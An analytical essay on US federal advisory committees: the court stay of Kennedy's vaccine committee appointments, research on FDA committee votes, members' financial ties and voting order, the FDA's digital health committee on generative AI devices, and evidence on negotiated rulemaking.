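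The American Academy of Pediatrics and other medical groups had sued in July 2025. In *Memorandum and Order on Plaintiffs’ Motion for Preliminary Injunction*, issued on 16 March by the federal district court in Massachusetts, Murphy (2026) found that they would probably win their claim that the new committee was not fairly balanced. The government argued that every member had an advanced degree and that the group covered a wide range of clinical and research work. Murphy accepted that many members were experts in their own fields, but held that balance depends on the committee's function, which is to advise on vaccines.

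Judge Murphy found that only six of the fifteen sitting members appeared to have meaningful experience with vaccines, "even under the most generous reading". Six others appeared to have no vaccine expertise; they included a psychiatrist, a children's heart specialist and a transplant surgeon. The remaining three had some relevant background, but too little. One of them was a professor of operations management with two papers on vaccines, both from 2025. Murphy only assumed that two of the first six were qualified. Kennedy had appointed those two in late February, after the plaintiffs filed their motion. That leaves at most four of the thirteen disputed members with adequate experience.

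This count is approximate because Murphy worked mostly from short biographies on the CDC's website. The government had offered little else, and Murphy conceded that a fuller record might show more experience. One of the three borderline members had studied tuberculosis and other infectious diseases for over twenty years. Someone with that background could reasonably sit on a vaccine committee. A looser test would raise the total by one or two, but the group would still not be a committee of vaccine specialists.

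Murphy gave equal weight to how Kennedy had chosen the members. Selection used to take about two years and included a broad call for candidates, letters of recommendation, conflict-of-interest forms and review by a steering committee. Even on the most generous estimate, the new appointments took less than four months, and the department published no notice asking for nominations. It also gave no reason for departing from ACIP's membership balance plan, which set out how the department would achieve a fair mix of members. The government had dropped the general requirement for such plans in December 2025, but ACIP still had one.

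Murphy found the balance claim strong enough, so he did not decide whether Kennedy had improperly influenced the committee. Therefore, if a more careful secretary held a proper public call for names and then appointed fifteen vaccine researchers who all shared one unusual opinion, this ruling would be of limited help to anyone who sued. The plaintiffs would have to prove that a group of qualified people lacked balance, which is much harder than pointing to a missing qualification.

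Murphy's order was a stay, which suspends an action while a case goes on. Murphy chose it as a milder remedy than an injunction, though people often call it an injunction. The stay covered all thirteen appointments, the votes the new committee had taken and the January cut to the childhood vaccine schedule. It included members whose experience Murphy had not faulted, because Murphy found that the selection process had tainted the whole group. The order did not forbid ACIP to meet, but the committee could not meet with nearly all its members suspended.

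The government appealed only the part about the thirteen members. The Justice Department's *Reply Brief for Federal Defendants-Appellants* (2026) argues that each appointment is a personnel choice that courts cannot review, and that the order puts an executive committee under judicial control. It accepts that the fair-balance rule is enforceable, but says that challengers should contest the final decisions that rely on an unbalanced committee. Challengers would still have a remedy against ACIP, because its votes change insurance coverage, but they would have little remedy against a committee whose advice shapes a draft and is never the stated basis for a decision.

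The First Circuit heard the case on 6 October 2026. Chief Judge David Barron said the order did not explain why the law allowed or justified blocking the appointees, according to Raymond (2026), in *US appeals court weighs block on Kennedy's vaccine panel appointments*. The plaintiffs' lawyer replied that the order gave "important protection for America's public health". The judges' doubts that Raymond reports concerned the remedy more than the finding that the committee lacked balance. The government has not contested that finding in this appeal, so it might stand even if the court reverses the order. News outlets had reported no decision by early December.

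The country has had no working vaccine committee in the meantime. By the time of the argument, ACIP had not met since March and had cancelled two meetings. Rochelle Walensky, a Harvard professor of medicine, said the gap had left questions unanswered, such as whether to give an extra early dose of vaccine during the current measles outbreak (IDSA Reporter, *ACIP disruption leaves vaccine policy questions unresolved*, 2026). The department was taking nominations for new members until 31 December.

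Kennedy's department has other ways to get the policies it wants. Walensky said a new charter in June 2026 narrowed the committee's role in recommending vaccines and put more emphasis on alternative ways to prevent disease. The President can also act without the committee. After a legal setback, Trump signed an executive order that recommended fewer vaccines for most children, according to Law360's *Trump Revives Push To Reduce Kids' Vaccine Schedule*.

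### Capture by the appointing official

Carpenter and Moss use the term "regulatory capture" only for capture by industry, but an official who appoints a committee's members can capture it in a similar way. The members give the answer the official wanted, and the public takes it as the finding of independent experts. This requires less effort than industry capture because the official needs no lobbyists and can replace every member in a week. The two kinds of capture can also reinforce each other. In 2017 the Environmental Protection Agency barred scientists who held its research grants from serving on its committees, while scientists paid by industry could still serve. That directive was the subject of the *Wheeler* case.

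Defenders of Kennedy's approach can reasonably reply that voters elect governments to change policy and that a government may choose its own advisers. An earlier secretary had chosen the members Kennedy dismissed. Feinstein and Hemel found that administrations of both parties prefer sympathetic advisers, and they argue that this makes agencies more responsive to elections. The theory of advice also gives the reply some support. An adviser who wants exactly what the official wants has no reason to exaggerate, so the official can believe a precise report, which makes a like-minded expert more useful to the official than a hostile one.

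That argument works only if the adviser knows the facts. Sharing the secretary's goals does not help a psychiatrist judge how long protection from a vaccine lasts. The argument also covers only advice that the official alone will use. Congress, which is also elected, tied insurance coverage to ACIP's recommendations, and doctors and parents rely on the committee as a check on the department. They learn little when members agree with the secretary who picked them for their views. A president should be free to choose private advisers. But where a statute gives a committee's conclusions legal effect, or an agency cites them as independent support for a rule, the appointing official should have much less freedom to choose its members.

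Feinstein and Hemel suggest that Congress could write more specific membership criteria, such as a requirement of partisan balance. For a scientific committee, criteria about expertise would probably do more good, since a panel split evenly between the parties could still lack expertise in vaccines. Murphy could test ACIP's members against such criteria because the committee's charter contained them. But the department writes that charter and can change it at each renewal, while only Congress could change criteria in a statute.

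## How far committee advice and members' financial ties move decisions

The FDA publishes transcripts of its advisory committee meetings, with each member's vote, so researchers can compare advisers' recommendations with the agency's decisions and with the advisers' financial ties. Most of this research concerns decisions on single drugs, where one company has a lot to gain or lose. A rule spreads its costs over a whole industry, so the findings apply only roughly to rulemaking.

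### How a meeting works

When the FDA's reviewers are worried about a new diabetes drug's effect on the heart, the agency can decide on its own or consult an advisory committee first. If it consults a committee, the company and the agency's reviewers each write a briefing paper. The public typically gets these papers only two business days before the meeting, according to Public Citizen's *Comments at the FDA's Public Meeting*, in which the consumer group asked for five to seven.

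Voting members send the FDA a form listing their financial interests, and an official reads out a conflict-of-interest statement when the meeting opens. The company presents its trials, the FDA's reviewers present their own analysis, and members question both. Patients, doctors and campaigners then speak at a public hearing. The members discuss the evidence and vote simultaneously on a question that the FDA has written, such as whether the drug's benefits outweigh its risks. They then explain their votes. The FDA makes its decision weeks or months later.

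### How often the FDA agrees with its committees

Daval, Teng and colleagues (2023), in *Association of Advisory Committee Votes With US Food and Drug Administration Decision-Making*, compared the minutes of all 409 meetings that the FDA's drug committees held from 2010 to 2021 with what the agency then did. They excluded meetings without a relevant vote, ties, votes that a later vote replaced and a few they could not classify. By November 2022, the FDA had acted in line with 262 of the remaining 298 votes, or 88%. The rate was about the same for new drugs, new uses of existing drugs and safety measures such as extra warnings.

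Whether the FDA is stricter or looser than its advisers depends on when one looks. The table shows the votes on new drugs.

| When Daval and colleagues checked | Yes vote, approved | Yes vote, not approved | No vote, approved | No vote, not approved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One year after the vote | 127 | 22 | 8 | 58 |
| November 2022 | 142 | 5 | 20 | 40 |

After one year, the FDA had departed from its advisers' recommendations 30 times and was stricter than they were in 22 of those cases. By November 2022 there were 25 departures, and in 20 of them the FDA had approved a drug its advisers had voted against. In *Association Between Food and Drug Administration Advisory Committee Recommendations and Agency Actions*, Zhang, Schwartz and Ross (2019) used a one-year limit for 376 voting meetings from 2008 to 2015. They found that the agency departed from the advice 22% of the time and was stricter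 in 75% of those cases, close to the 73% in the table's first row. The two studies therefore differ on direction mainly because a drug approved after fourteen months counts as a refusal in one and an approval in the other.

RAPS, a society for regulatory affairs professionals, reports that the FDA departed from the committee's advice in 13 of the 27 safety meetings that Zhang and colleagues covered, and in 12 of those 13 it did less than the committee wanted. So within a year the agency tended to leave things as they were, whether the committee wanted to approve a drug or add a warning.

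Approvals after a negative vote came a median of 700 days later, compared with 74 days after a positive one. The longer delay gives a company time to produce new data, which means many approvals after a negative vote did not really overrule the advice. But the FDA seldom showed the new data to the committee. Of the 26 drugs that a committee first rejected and the agency later approved, only six went back for a second vote, and all six received a positive one.

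### Why agreement does not prove influence

Some of the 88% agreement would occur by chance. In the second row of the table, the committees voted for 71% of the drugs and the FDA approved 78%. If the FDA had approved that share without looking at the votes, it would still have agreed with the committees about 62% of the time. Advisers and agency staff also read the same trials, and when the evidence is strong they will reach the same answer independently. Daval and colleagues accept that the advisers may persuade the FDA, that they may predict a decision it would have made anyway, and that the FDA may organize the meeting to favour the result it wants.

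The FDA has wide discretion over which cases it sends to advisory committees, and it can raise its rate of agreement with them by not asking when it expects a no. An earlier study that Daval and colleagues cite found that the share of new drugs going to a committee before approval fell from over half in 2010 to 6% in 2021. In 2021 the agency's vaccine committee declined to endorse a third dose of Pfizer's Covid vaccine for the general population. The FDA authorized it a few months later without asking the committee again.

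The FDA also chooses many of the voters for particular meetings. Chaudhry, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Temporary FDA Advisory Committee Members, Recommendations, and Agency Actions, 2017-2021*, found that temporary members made up half of the voters at 88 drug meetings. This makes it easy for the agency to fill a panel with people who share its view, though there is little sign of this in the study. The majority view among temporary members matched the agency's later action 87.5% of the time, compared with 80.7% for permanent members, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

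Finally, the FDA writes the questions its committees vote on. It asked committees whether approval of two cancer drugs, selinexor and olaparib, should wait for further trial results. Both committees voted to wait, and the FDA approved both drugs before the results came in. If it had asked whether the benefits outweighed the risks, some of the same members might have voted yes, and the FDA's decisions might have been recorded as agreeing with the committees.

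Selection can also make the 88% agreement rate more impressive. Doherty (2013) argues in *Seeking Experts* that agencies turn to committees when they are very uncertain about policy. If the FDA sends only its hardest cases to committees, agreement should be less common than on routine applications, where the answer is easy to predict.

A better test of influence would record the FDA reviewers' views before the meeting and count how often the agency changed course when the committee disagreed with them. The agreement studies do not do this, but they show that a vote can make a decision more damaging to the agency without changing it. In 2021 the FDA approved aducanumab, an Alzheimer's drug, despite a nearly unanimous committee vote against it, and this considerably damaged the agency's reputation.

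### Members' financial ties

If committee votes influence the FDA's decisions, it matters whether members' financial ties influence their votes. The largest study of this question, *Revisiting financial conflicts of interest in FDA advisory committees* (Pham-Kanter, 2014), matched the votes of 1,379 drug committee members to the financial interests they had reported. It covers 15,739 individual votes on 1,168 questions at 379 meetings from 1997 to 2011.

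Pham-Kanter distinguished members with financial ties only to the sponsor (the company whose drug was under review) from members with ties to both the sponsor and its competitors. Members with ties only to the sponsor had 1.49 times the odds of voting in its favor that members without ties had (p = 0.03). If a member without ties would vote yes 60% of the time, a member with ties only to the sponsor would do so 69% of the time. For members who sat on an advisory board for the sponsor alone, the odds ratio was 4.97 (p = 0.005), which would raise the figure to 88%. Members with ties to both the sponsor and its competitors had an odds ratio of 1.16, which could easily be chance (p = 0.48).

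This pattern makes financial sense, because a doctor who advises every company in a field has little to gain from any one company's success, and one company's new drug may hurt the others. But the evidence that mixed ties are harmless is weaker than it sounds. Based on the p-value, the data are compatible with any ratio from about 0.8 to 1.75, including 1.49. The estimate for advisory boards is also imprecise, with a plausible range of about 1.6 to 15, so its direction is more reliable than its size.

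The study also can't show that the money changed anyone's mind. Companies like to hire doctors who already think well of their drugs, and such a doctor might vote yes without the fee. This makes little difference to an agency choosing a panel, because the tie predicts the vote either way. It matters more to anyone who hopes that giving up the fee a month before the meeting can make a member impartial.

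An earlier and smaller study seems to point the other way. In *Financial Conflict of Interest Disclosure* (2006), Lurie and colleagues at Public Citizen examined 221 drug meetings from 2001 to 2004. At least one voter disclosed a conflict at 73% of them, but the FDA excluded only 1% of members. Removing the votes of everyone with a conflict did not change the result at any of the 76 meetings that had a usable yes-or-no vote on a product.

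This finding is weaker than it appears, because only 43 of the 76 meetings had any conflicted votes to remove. Removing those votes made the margin less favourable to the drug in 31 of the 43 meetings, typically by three votes, more favourable in eight, and no different in four. The method also doesn't account for anything conflicted members said in the discussion to persuade the others.

The findings of Pham-Kanter and of Lurie and colleagues could both be right, because a biased vote rarely decides a meeting. If 12 members of a 13-member panel vote independently, each with a 60% chance of voting yes, they will split six to six in about 18% of meetings. An exclusive financial tie that raises the last member's chance of voting yes from 60% to 69% would then change the result in about one meeting in 60. On real panels, votes are not fully independent because members all see the same data,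 and several members may have financial ties.

When several members of a committee have financial ties, those ties can decide its recommendation. In 2005 the FDA convened a committee on three painkillers known as COX-2 inhibitors. Members who had taken consulting fees from the manufacturers cast 93% of their votes in favour of the drugs, compared with 56% for the other members. Without the members who had taken fees, the committee would have recommended taking two of the three drugs off the market. Lurie and colleagues did not include this meeting in their study, because it fell outside the years they covered and because the FDA did not class it as a meeting about a specific product.

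Lurie and colleagues also found that members with ties to a competitor were about 20% more likely to vote for the drug, although its approval would presumably hurt the company paying them. Pham-Kanter's account does not explain this. They found no clear effect of ties to the sponsor, but they had only 11 meetings in which to look for one. One explanation they suggest is that members with any tie to industry may be friendlier to industry in general.

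Cooper and Golec (2019), in *Conflicts of Interest on Committees of Experts*, found a weak tendency for members with conflicts to vote for approval when they used the FDA's own narrow measure of conflict. With a broader measure, conflicted members were significantly less likely to vote for approval. Members' characteristics, such as their level of expertise, predicted their votes better than financial conflicts did.

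One possible explanation for the reversal is that a broad measure of ties includes the most sought-after specialists, who have worked for many companies and are also quick to see the flaws in a trial. *Experts and Financial Ties* (2016) also starts from the concern that industry ties may go along with expertise. If so, a simple comparison of members with and without ties mixes the effect of money with the effect of knowledge. Pham-Kanter's measure of exclusive ties is less exposed to this problem, because a sought-after specialist will usually have more than one client.

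Gentilini, Raymakers and Rand (2026), in *Conflicts of Interest in United States Food and Drug Administration Advisory Committees*, reviewed 18 studies and found mixed evidence linking members' conflicts to their votes. Ties may still have an effect, because a study that pools every kind of tie, as Lurie and colleagues did in one of their measures, would dilute a bias that comes mainly from exclusive ties. On balance, the evidence suggests a modest bias among members tied only to the sponsor and probably a larger one among members of the sponsor's advisory boards. These biases appear to have changed few outcomes. The studies support no firm conclusion about mixed ties.

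### Who speaks for the public

The evidence on the public hearing is more consistent. Gentilini and colleagues found that speakers with financial conflicts had 3.0 to 6.1 times the odds of giving favourable testimony. A later study by Leah Rand, a co-author of the review, and others examined 161 drug meetings from 2015 to 2023. According to Mass General Brigham's summary, *Those with Positive Experiences or Conflicts of Interest Dominate FDA Drug Advisory Meetings*, 82% of the 1,481 testimonies supported approval, and 43% of speakers disclosed a conflict, usually money from a drug manufacturer to them or their organization. Disclosure is voluntary, so the true share with conflicts may be higher.

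Speakers with a conflict were 11% more likely to support the drug, a smaller gap than the earlier odds ratios suggest. Personal experience seems to have mattered more. Of the patients and relatives who had used the drug, often in a clinical trial, 99% supported approval. Their testimony is valuable but comes from a skewed sample, since people whom a drug failed or harmed are less likely to travel to a hearing. Public health advocates without ties to a particular disease group were the only type of speaker to mostly oppose approval, doing so in 72% of their testimonies.

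The study did not test whether this testimony changes votes. Zhang and colleagues found that public statements did not predict disagreement between the committee and the FDA, but this does not rule out influence, because the same speakers could have swayed both.

The law also requires committees to include a consumer representative, and they usually include a patient representative too. Kanter and Mankowitz (2026), in *Prevalence of ties to industry-funded organizations among patient and consumer representatives*, looked at 234 voting meetings from 2013 to 2022. At 38% of the meetings, at least one of these representatives was active in an advocacy group that took money from drug companies. At 11%, the group had taken money from the sponsor itself. These ties often went undisclosed at the meetings. An agency that counts on such a member to offset industry influence may be wrong about the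 member's bias.

### Copying earlier votes

Members can also sway one another. FDA committee members voted aloud in turn until 2007, so later voters knew how earlier ones had voted. That year the FDA switched to simultaneous voting. In *Do Expert Panelists Herd?*, Newham and Midjord (2019) used the switch to estimate that about half of the members had been willing to vote against their own assessment if earlier votes pointed the other way. They estimated that about 9% of the votes cast in turn were actually copied in this way. The second figure is much lower because members who were willing to copy had no need to when earlier votes matched their own view. Both estimates depend on a model of members' private beliefs, which nobody observed.

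*Incentivizing Information Exchange Within Groups* covers 563 meetings on drugs and devices from 1999 to 2016. About 45% of votes were unanimous before committees switched to simultaneous voting in 2007, and 26% were afterwards. The paper attributes most of this fall to better discussion. Members could no longer wait to see how colleagues voted, so they had to ask them questions beforehand. After the switch, members questioned each other more, shared the speaking time more equally and covered more topics.

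The same paper has rare evidence about the quality of advice. Among drugs that committees recommended and the FDA approved, the share later withdrawn or given a boxed warning, the FDA's most serious kind, fell after the switch to simultaneous voting. This suggests that decisions improved, but simultaneous voting may explain only part of the change, because Congress tightened the conflict-of-interest rules in the same year and there has been less time for newer drugs' side effects to emerge.

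Simultaneous voting does not remove the influence of those who speak first. *Does Seating Location Impact Voting Behavior on Food and Drug Administration Advisory Committees?* examines split votes on a heart-device panel from 1997 to 2005. Members whose seats put them late in the speaking order were more likely to end up in the minority, even when everyone voted at once. Perhaps early doubters can win people over, but most members have made up their minds by the time later doubters speak.

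### The price of strict exclusion

Excluding members with financial ties to prevent biased votes can leave a committee without the expertise it needs. In 2005 the FDA asked a committee about the heart risks of muraglitazar, a diabetes drug, but the panel had no cardiologist, partly because the committee's only one had a conflict of interest.

Congress tightened the rules in the FDA Amendments Act of 2007, which limited the waivers that let members with conflicts of interest take part. Cooper and Golec found that members' average expertise fell sharply afterward and that votes for approval rose, which was not what Congress intended. The fall in expertise is the firmer result. The rise in approvals coincided with the move to simultaneous voting, and *Incentivizing Information Exchange Within Groups* also reports a slight increase in recommendations for approval after 2007, so it is hard to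 tell whether the waiver limits or the voting change was responsible. Congress relaxed the rules in 2012.

Strict conflict-of-interest rules also leave seats empty while staff look for replacements. A study described in The Gray Sheet's *FDA Proposes Changes To Advisory Committee Voting Procedures* concluded that panels with no conflicts would be expensive and slow to assemble and would probably exclude many of the best-qualified people. The FDA can fill gaps with temporary members, but Newham and Midjord found that temporary members were more likely than permanent ones to copy other members' votes.

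Lurie and colleagues thought the difficulty of finding experts without conflicts was exaggerated, because seven of the 16 committees they studied had kept their conflict rates at or below 20%. The rates ranged from 10% on the reproductive health committee to 51% on the anaesthetics committee. That could mean that some officials tried harder than others, or that in some fields nearly every specialist works with industry. Committees that excluded members with conflicts would lose little expertise in the first case but a lot in the second.

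Members who look better on paper may not give better advice either. In *Innovation Adoption by Committee*, Canen and Iaryczower (2024) modeled committee decisions using transcripts and votes from 2007 to 2020. They estimated that seven of 15 committees would reach the correct recommendation more than 80% of the time, and that four would do so less than half the time. "Correct" here means correct according to the model, since there is no independent record of which drugs deserved approval. The weak committees had adequate information, but their members put too much weight on avoiding one kind of error, such as rejecting a good drug. In the model, replacing members with government scientists or researchers from leading institutions did not reliably help, and cutting discussion time usually made decisions worse.

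Pham-Kanter's results point to a narrower rule, under which the FDA would exclude people tied only to the sponsor, starting with members of the sponsor's advisory board, and be readier to keep specialists with clients across the field. If regulators simply count ties, Pham-Kanter told Relias Media, "we will lose some good along with the bad." Keeping specialists with several clients is the riskier part of the rule because the data on mixed ties are limited. If an excluded expert knows something nobody else does, the agency can let that person present evidence and answer questions without voting.

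### The committee on digital health

The FDA has also sought outside advice on AI through its Digital Health Advisory Committee, which first met in November 2024 to discuss medical devices that rely on generative AI. The committee has nine core voting members, chosen by the commissioner or a delegate, and adds temporary members to suit the topic. At that meeting, it advised on general policy and had no product to vote on, so there is no agreement rate to calculate.

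Most advice on AI rules will probably concern general matters rather than specific products, and disclosure has been weaker for general matters. Lurie and colleagues found that 34% of voters at general meetings had a conflict of interest, compared with 23% at meetings on a specific product. The transcripts gave no details for 60% of the conflicts at general meetings and 14% of those at product meetings. These figures are twenty years old. At the 2024 meeting, an official announced that all members complied with conflict-of-interest law (FDA, *Summary Minutes for Day 2*, 2024), but that law is looser for general matters.

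The FDA's *24 Hour Summary of the Digital Health Advisory Committee* (2024) lists what members wanted manufacturers to submit before a device goes on sale, including its intended use, whether a person checks the output, the data used in testing, how often the device produces false information, and whether it gives the same answer twice. The hardest problem was a device built on another company's foundation model, a large general-purpose model that the manufacturer adapts. The manufacturer may know little about the model's training data, and the model may change after the device is on the market. Members recommended supplying the available information, finding ways to reduce the remaining uncertainty, and including a plan to monitor the device in use. They did not settle what the FDA should do if the model's developer refuses to share information.

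In November 2025 the committee considered a hypothetical prescription chatbot for treating adults with major depression. According to the FDA's *24 Hour Summary of the Digital Health Advisory Committee* (2025), members were more comfortable with it for mild symptoms than for moderate or severe ones. They wanted long, high-quality trials by independent investigators before the device could diagnose and treat people without a clinician. They also wanted it to tell users clearly that it was not a human therapist. They agreed that the field first needed a common way to classify devices by autonomy and level of impact.

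On 18 August 2026 the FDA (2026) published a discussion paper on regulating generative AI devices and asked for comments on risk assessment, evidence before sale and monitoring afterwards. According to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026), the paper proposes sorting devices by how independently they act and how serious a wrong output would be. This proposal is very close to what the committee had asked for nine months earlier, and the topics for comment match those of its first meeting.

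The match in topics is only weak evidence that the committee influenced the discussion paper, because the FDA wrote the committee's questions. The two-part classification is better evidence because it appears in the members' answers. But an outside speaker had shown the committee a similar scale for self-driving cars, and device regulation has long considered severity of harm. FDA officials also took part in a meeting on AI in healthcare that the Chamber held in July, a month before the paper came out. More than 500 comments with competing advice have since arrived, according to RAPS's *GenAI*. The paper is not binding, and the FDA would have to turn it into guidance or a proposed rule before the committee's advice could affect what a manufacturer must do.

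## What happens when interested parties negotiate the rule

Members of an FDA committee vote on a question that the agency has written, and the agency can ignore the answer. In negotiated rulemaking, committee members help write the rule itself, and any one of them can block an agreement. Supporters expected this method to produce rules faster, reduce lawsuits, and improve the rules. Researchers have tested the claims about speed and lawsuits, though on few cases, and have asked participants about the quality of the rules.

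### From first notice to final rule

The Negotiated Rulemaking Act of 1990 gave a firm legal basis to a method that agencies had used since 1983, when the Federal Aviation Administration negotiated limits on pilots' flying hours. The main influence on the method was Philip Harter, a lawyer who in 1982 blamed the troubles of ordinary rulemaking on the defensive, arm's-length way agencies and affected parties dealt with each other.

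Suppose the agency with the imaginary AI testing rule wants to negotiate it. It can first hire a convener to find out which groups the rule would affect and whether they would bargain. The head of the agency must then decide whether negotiation is in the public interest. The factors listed in the Act include the number of interests at stake, the chance of balanced representation, the chance that the parties will negotiate in good faith and agree within a fixed time, the risk of delay, and the agency's resources. The agency must also consider whether it will use the agreed text as its proposal, as far as its legal duties allow. Schuck and Kochevar (2014) point out in *Reg Neg Redux* that willingness to use the text is only one factor in this decision.

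Next the agency publishes a notice that lists the subject, the affected interests, the proposed committee members and a target date for the proposed rule. Groups that feel unrepresented have at least 30 days to object or apply for a seat. The agency can still decide against negotiating, but it must publish its reasons. Courts cannot review its choice of members, so an excluded safety group could not bring the kind of suit that suspended the vaccine committee.

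The agency has at least one seat on the committee, and its representative has the same rights and duties as the other members. It can nominate an impartial facilitator to chair the meetings, but the committee must approve the choice by consensus. The Act defines consensus as unanimous agreement, unless the members unanimously accept a lower standard. In practice, committees often apply this definition loosely. *Regulatory Negotiation and the Legitimacy Benefit* (Freeman and Langbein, 2000) reports that 52% of interviewed participants in EPA negotiations took consensus to mean unanimity, while 36% described something looser, such as a text everyone could live with.

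If the members agree, the agency normally publishes their text as a proposed rule, and the usual comment period follows. Anyone who could sue over an ordinary rule can sue over a negotiated one, and the Act bars courts from giving the negotiated rule more deference.

### What a veto is worth

Unanimity gives every member, including the agency, a veto over the committee's text. If the talks fail, the agency can still write its own rule, so each party has to compare the proposed deal with the rule it expects the agency to write. Harter built this comparison into the process. *In Memory of Phil Harter* (2023) describes an agency negotiator who could tell the others what the agency would probably do without an agreement.

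Suppose the agency would otherwise require a 60-day test before release. Developers want 20 days and safety groups want 90. If they negotiate only the length of the test, no change from 60 days can benefit both sides, because a shorter test is worse for the safety groups and a longer one is worse for the developers. With a second issue to trade, developers might accept 75 days for new models in return for an exemption for security patches, if delayed patches would hurt them more than the extra 15 days.

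The arrangement works badly if the agency lacks the staff or the authority to write a testing rule alone. The fallback is then a long delay or no rule at all, which may suit the developers. They lose nothing by refusing, and the other members can win their consent only by weakening the rule. If the fallback is very harsh, members will sign almost anything to avoid it. It is therefore hard to judge a rule from a unanimous vote without knowing what the members expected to happen if they failed to agree.

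A proposed rule that satisfies neither side can give both a reason to negotiate, as happened in the dispute over haze at the Grand Canyon, although those talks took place outside the Act. Coglianese (1997), in *Assessing Consensus*, describes how the EPA proposed in 1991 that a coal-fired power station in Arizona cut its sulphur emissions by 70%, averaged over 30 days, at an estimated cost of $2 billion. Environmental groups wanted a 90% cut, averaged over three hours. After two months, the two sides settled on a 90% cut averaged over a full year, which gave the groups the larger cut and the station's owners much more freedom in how to achieve it.

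Five water and irrigation districts that bought electricity from the station had no part in the deal, and they sued. The court upheld the rule, but the case shows that giving negotiators a veto does not protect people outside the negotiation.

The parties also have to believe that the agency will keep a deal, or they will not reveal what they could accept. In the 1990s, companies that service student loans sued the Education Department, claiming it had broken commitments made during a negotiation, but they lost. An agency could hardly run an honest comment period if it had already bound itself to the negotiated text, but a party that makes concessions to get a deal risks having the agency change it later.

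### Time and lawsuits

By the end of 1996, federal agencies had announced 67 negotiated rulemakings, of which 35 were finished, 13 abandoned and 19 still pending. Coglianese looked for all the negotiated rules, then focused on the EPA, which had finished 12, more than any other agency.

An earlier study by Cornelius Kerwin and Scott Furlong compared four negotiated EPA rules with a large group of the agency's more substantial rules. The negotiated rules took 778 days on average and the larger group took 1,108, a difference of eleven months that the Clinton administration cited in promoting the method. Coglianese used all 12 finished negotiated rules, counted the days from the notice of negotiation to the final rule, and found an average difference of about three months. The difference disappeared when he added three unfinished rules and treated them as complete at the end of 1996.

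Supporters had also promised fewer lawsuits, and members of Congress often repeated that 80% of EPA rules ended up in court. Coglianese traced that figure to speeches by William Ruckelshaus, who had run the agency, and found no analysis behind it. In court records for 1987 to 1991, the rate was 26%. It was 35% for significant rules under the two statutes he examined more closely. *Litigating EPA Rules*, a later law-review article, also found that courts reviewed the agency's rules less often than was widely believed. Six of the 12 negotiated rules were challenged.

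| EPA rules | Negotiated | Comparison group |
|---|---|---|
| Average time, finished rules | 1,013 days | 1,108 days |
| Median time, finished rules | 777 days | 872 days |
| Average time, with three unfinished rules | 1,129 days | 1,108 days |
| Median time, with three unfinished rules | 1,104 days | 872 days |
| Challenged in court, all | 6 of 12 (50%) | 35% of significant rules; 26% of all rules |
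| Challenged in court, major rules | 3 of 4 (75%) | 57% |
| Challenged in court, other significant rules | 3 of 8 (37.5%) | 30% |

Coglianese concluded that negotiation saved no appreciable time and did not reduce litigation. It may also create disputes, because groups fight over who gets a seat, members disagree about what they agreed to, and a party that believes the agency broke a deal is angrier than one whose comments the agency rejected. For example, after the EPA negotiated a rule on cleaner petrol, it issued a separate rule that favoured ethanol producers, and the oil industry felt betrayed.

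### Harter's objections

Harter replied that Coglianese had measured the wrong things and made mistakes in measuring them. According to Freeman and Langbein's summary, Harter said that Coglianese used the wrong start and end dates and counted an abandoned negotiation as finished. After correcting those errors, Harter calculated that negotiation cut the time needed to make an EPA rule by about 32%.

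Much of this gap depends on which rules are included. The slowest of the 12 negotiated rules protected farm workers from pesticides. One party walked out of the talks, and the EPA issued the rule nearly seven years after announcing the negotiation. Without that rule, the average falls from 1,013 days to 876. Harter also objected to the figure for a rule on leaks from chemical plants. The EPA had folded that rule into a larger one after Congress amended the Clean Air Act. Without both rules, the average is 781 days, 30% below the comparison group.

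The exclusions aren't justified. An agency can't know in advance whether somebody will walk out of a negotiation, so its estimate of the time needed has to include the failures. Congress also delays ordinary rules, and the comparison group still includes those delayed rules. Harter's figure is closer to the time an agency saves when a negotiation goes well.

Harter has a better point about dates, because the two groups were timed differently. Kerwin and Furlong started counting when a rule entered the EPA's internal tracking system, while Coglianese started with the published notice. But Coglianese's method probably makes negotiation look faster than it was, because it leaves out the preparatory work before the notice. For the four rules that both studies timed, it gives 647 days instead of 778. The evidence is too thin to rule out a small time saving, but it does not support a large one.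 Negotiation also takes up more of people's time. The EPA reported that its negotiators spent far more time on these rules than managers normally would.

Harter argued that none of the rules challenged in court matched the text the parties had agreed on. This is nearly right about what committee members sued over. The water utilities' association objected to a monitoring procedure that the EPA had added after the proposal. The chemical industry sued partly over controls on compressors, which it had overlooked in the talks. An EPA official told Coglianese that he had noticed the oversight at the time. Members who sign an agreement seem mostly to respect what it covers.

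Lawsuits over a negotiated rule can challenge even the points the committee agreed on. In the negotiation over coatings for wooden furniture, the committee agreed to list certain chemicals as "of potential concern", and three chemical trade associations that had no seat on the committee sued over the list. Even when the agreed points go unchallenged, the agency gains little if it ends up in court over the others.

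Twelve rules are too few to show that negotiation causes lawsuits. If negotiated rules were challenged at the 35% rate for significant rules, six or more of the 12 would be challenged by chance about one time in five. The results are much harder to reconcile with supporters' promise of fewer lawsuits, because if negotiation had halved that rate, six or more challenges would occur only about one time in a hundred.

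Harter's last argument was that negotiated rules were better, so time and lawsuits mattered less. Coglianese (2001), in *Assessing the Advocacy of Negotiated Rulemaking*, replied that Harter had offered no credible evidence that the rules were better and that none of the other criticisms undercut the original findings. Coglianese was right about the missing evidence, and the best available substitute is participants' opinions.

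### What the participants thought

Kerwin and Laura Langbein interviewed just over 100 participants in eight EPA negotiations, then about 50 people involved in six ordinary EPA rules, matched to the negotiated ones by subject, period and statute. They asked both groups the same questions and did not ask anyone to compare the two methods, so the differences come from comparing the two groups' answers.

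The largest difference was in learning. According to Freeman and Langbein, 62% of negotiators said they had gained technical information, a better grasp of the issues or an understanding of other parties' positions, compared with 17% of participants in ordinary rulemaking. Nearly 20% of the ordinary group, but no negotiators, said they had learned nothing new. Negotiators mentioned other participants as a source of learning almost four times as often as they mentioned the EPA. This fits the theory of advice, in which opposed experts who can answer each other reveal more than one expert alone.

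Negotiators were also more satisfied with the final rule, even after Freeman and Langbein controlled for the type of rule, the participant's affiliation and how much the rule benefited the participant's organization. They call this a "legitimacy benefit" and think it matters more than saving time or money. They found no sign that it came from greater influence over the agency. Similar shares of negotiators (48%) and other participants (44%) thought that some party had disproportionate influence.

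The sample probably makes negotiation look better than it is. Seven of the eight talks succeeded, and Coglianese notes that only six of the 101 people interviewed in the first round came from the one that failed. The researchers dropped the bitter farm-worker case because they had trouble finding its participants. In an early draft of the comparison, 85% of negotiators and 76% of the others thought the benefits of taking part at least equalled the costs, a difference that could be due to chance.

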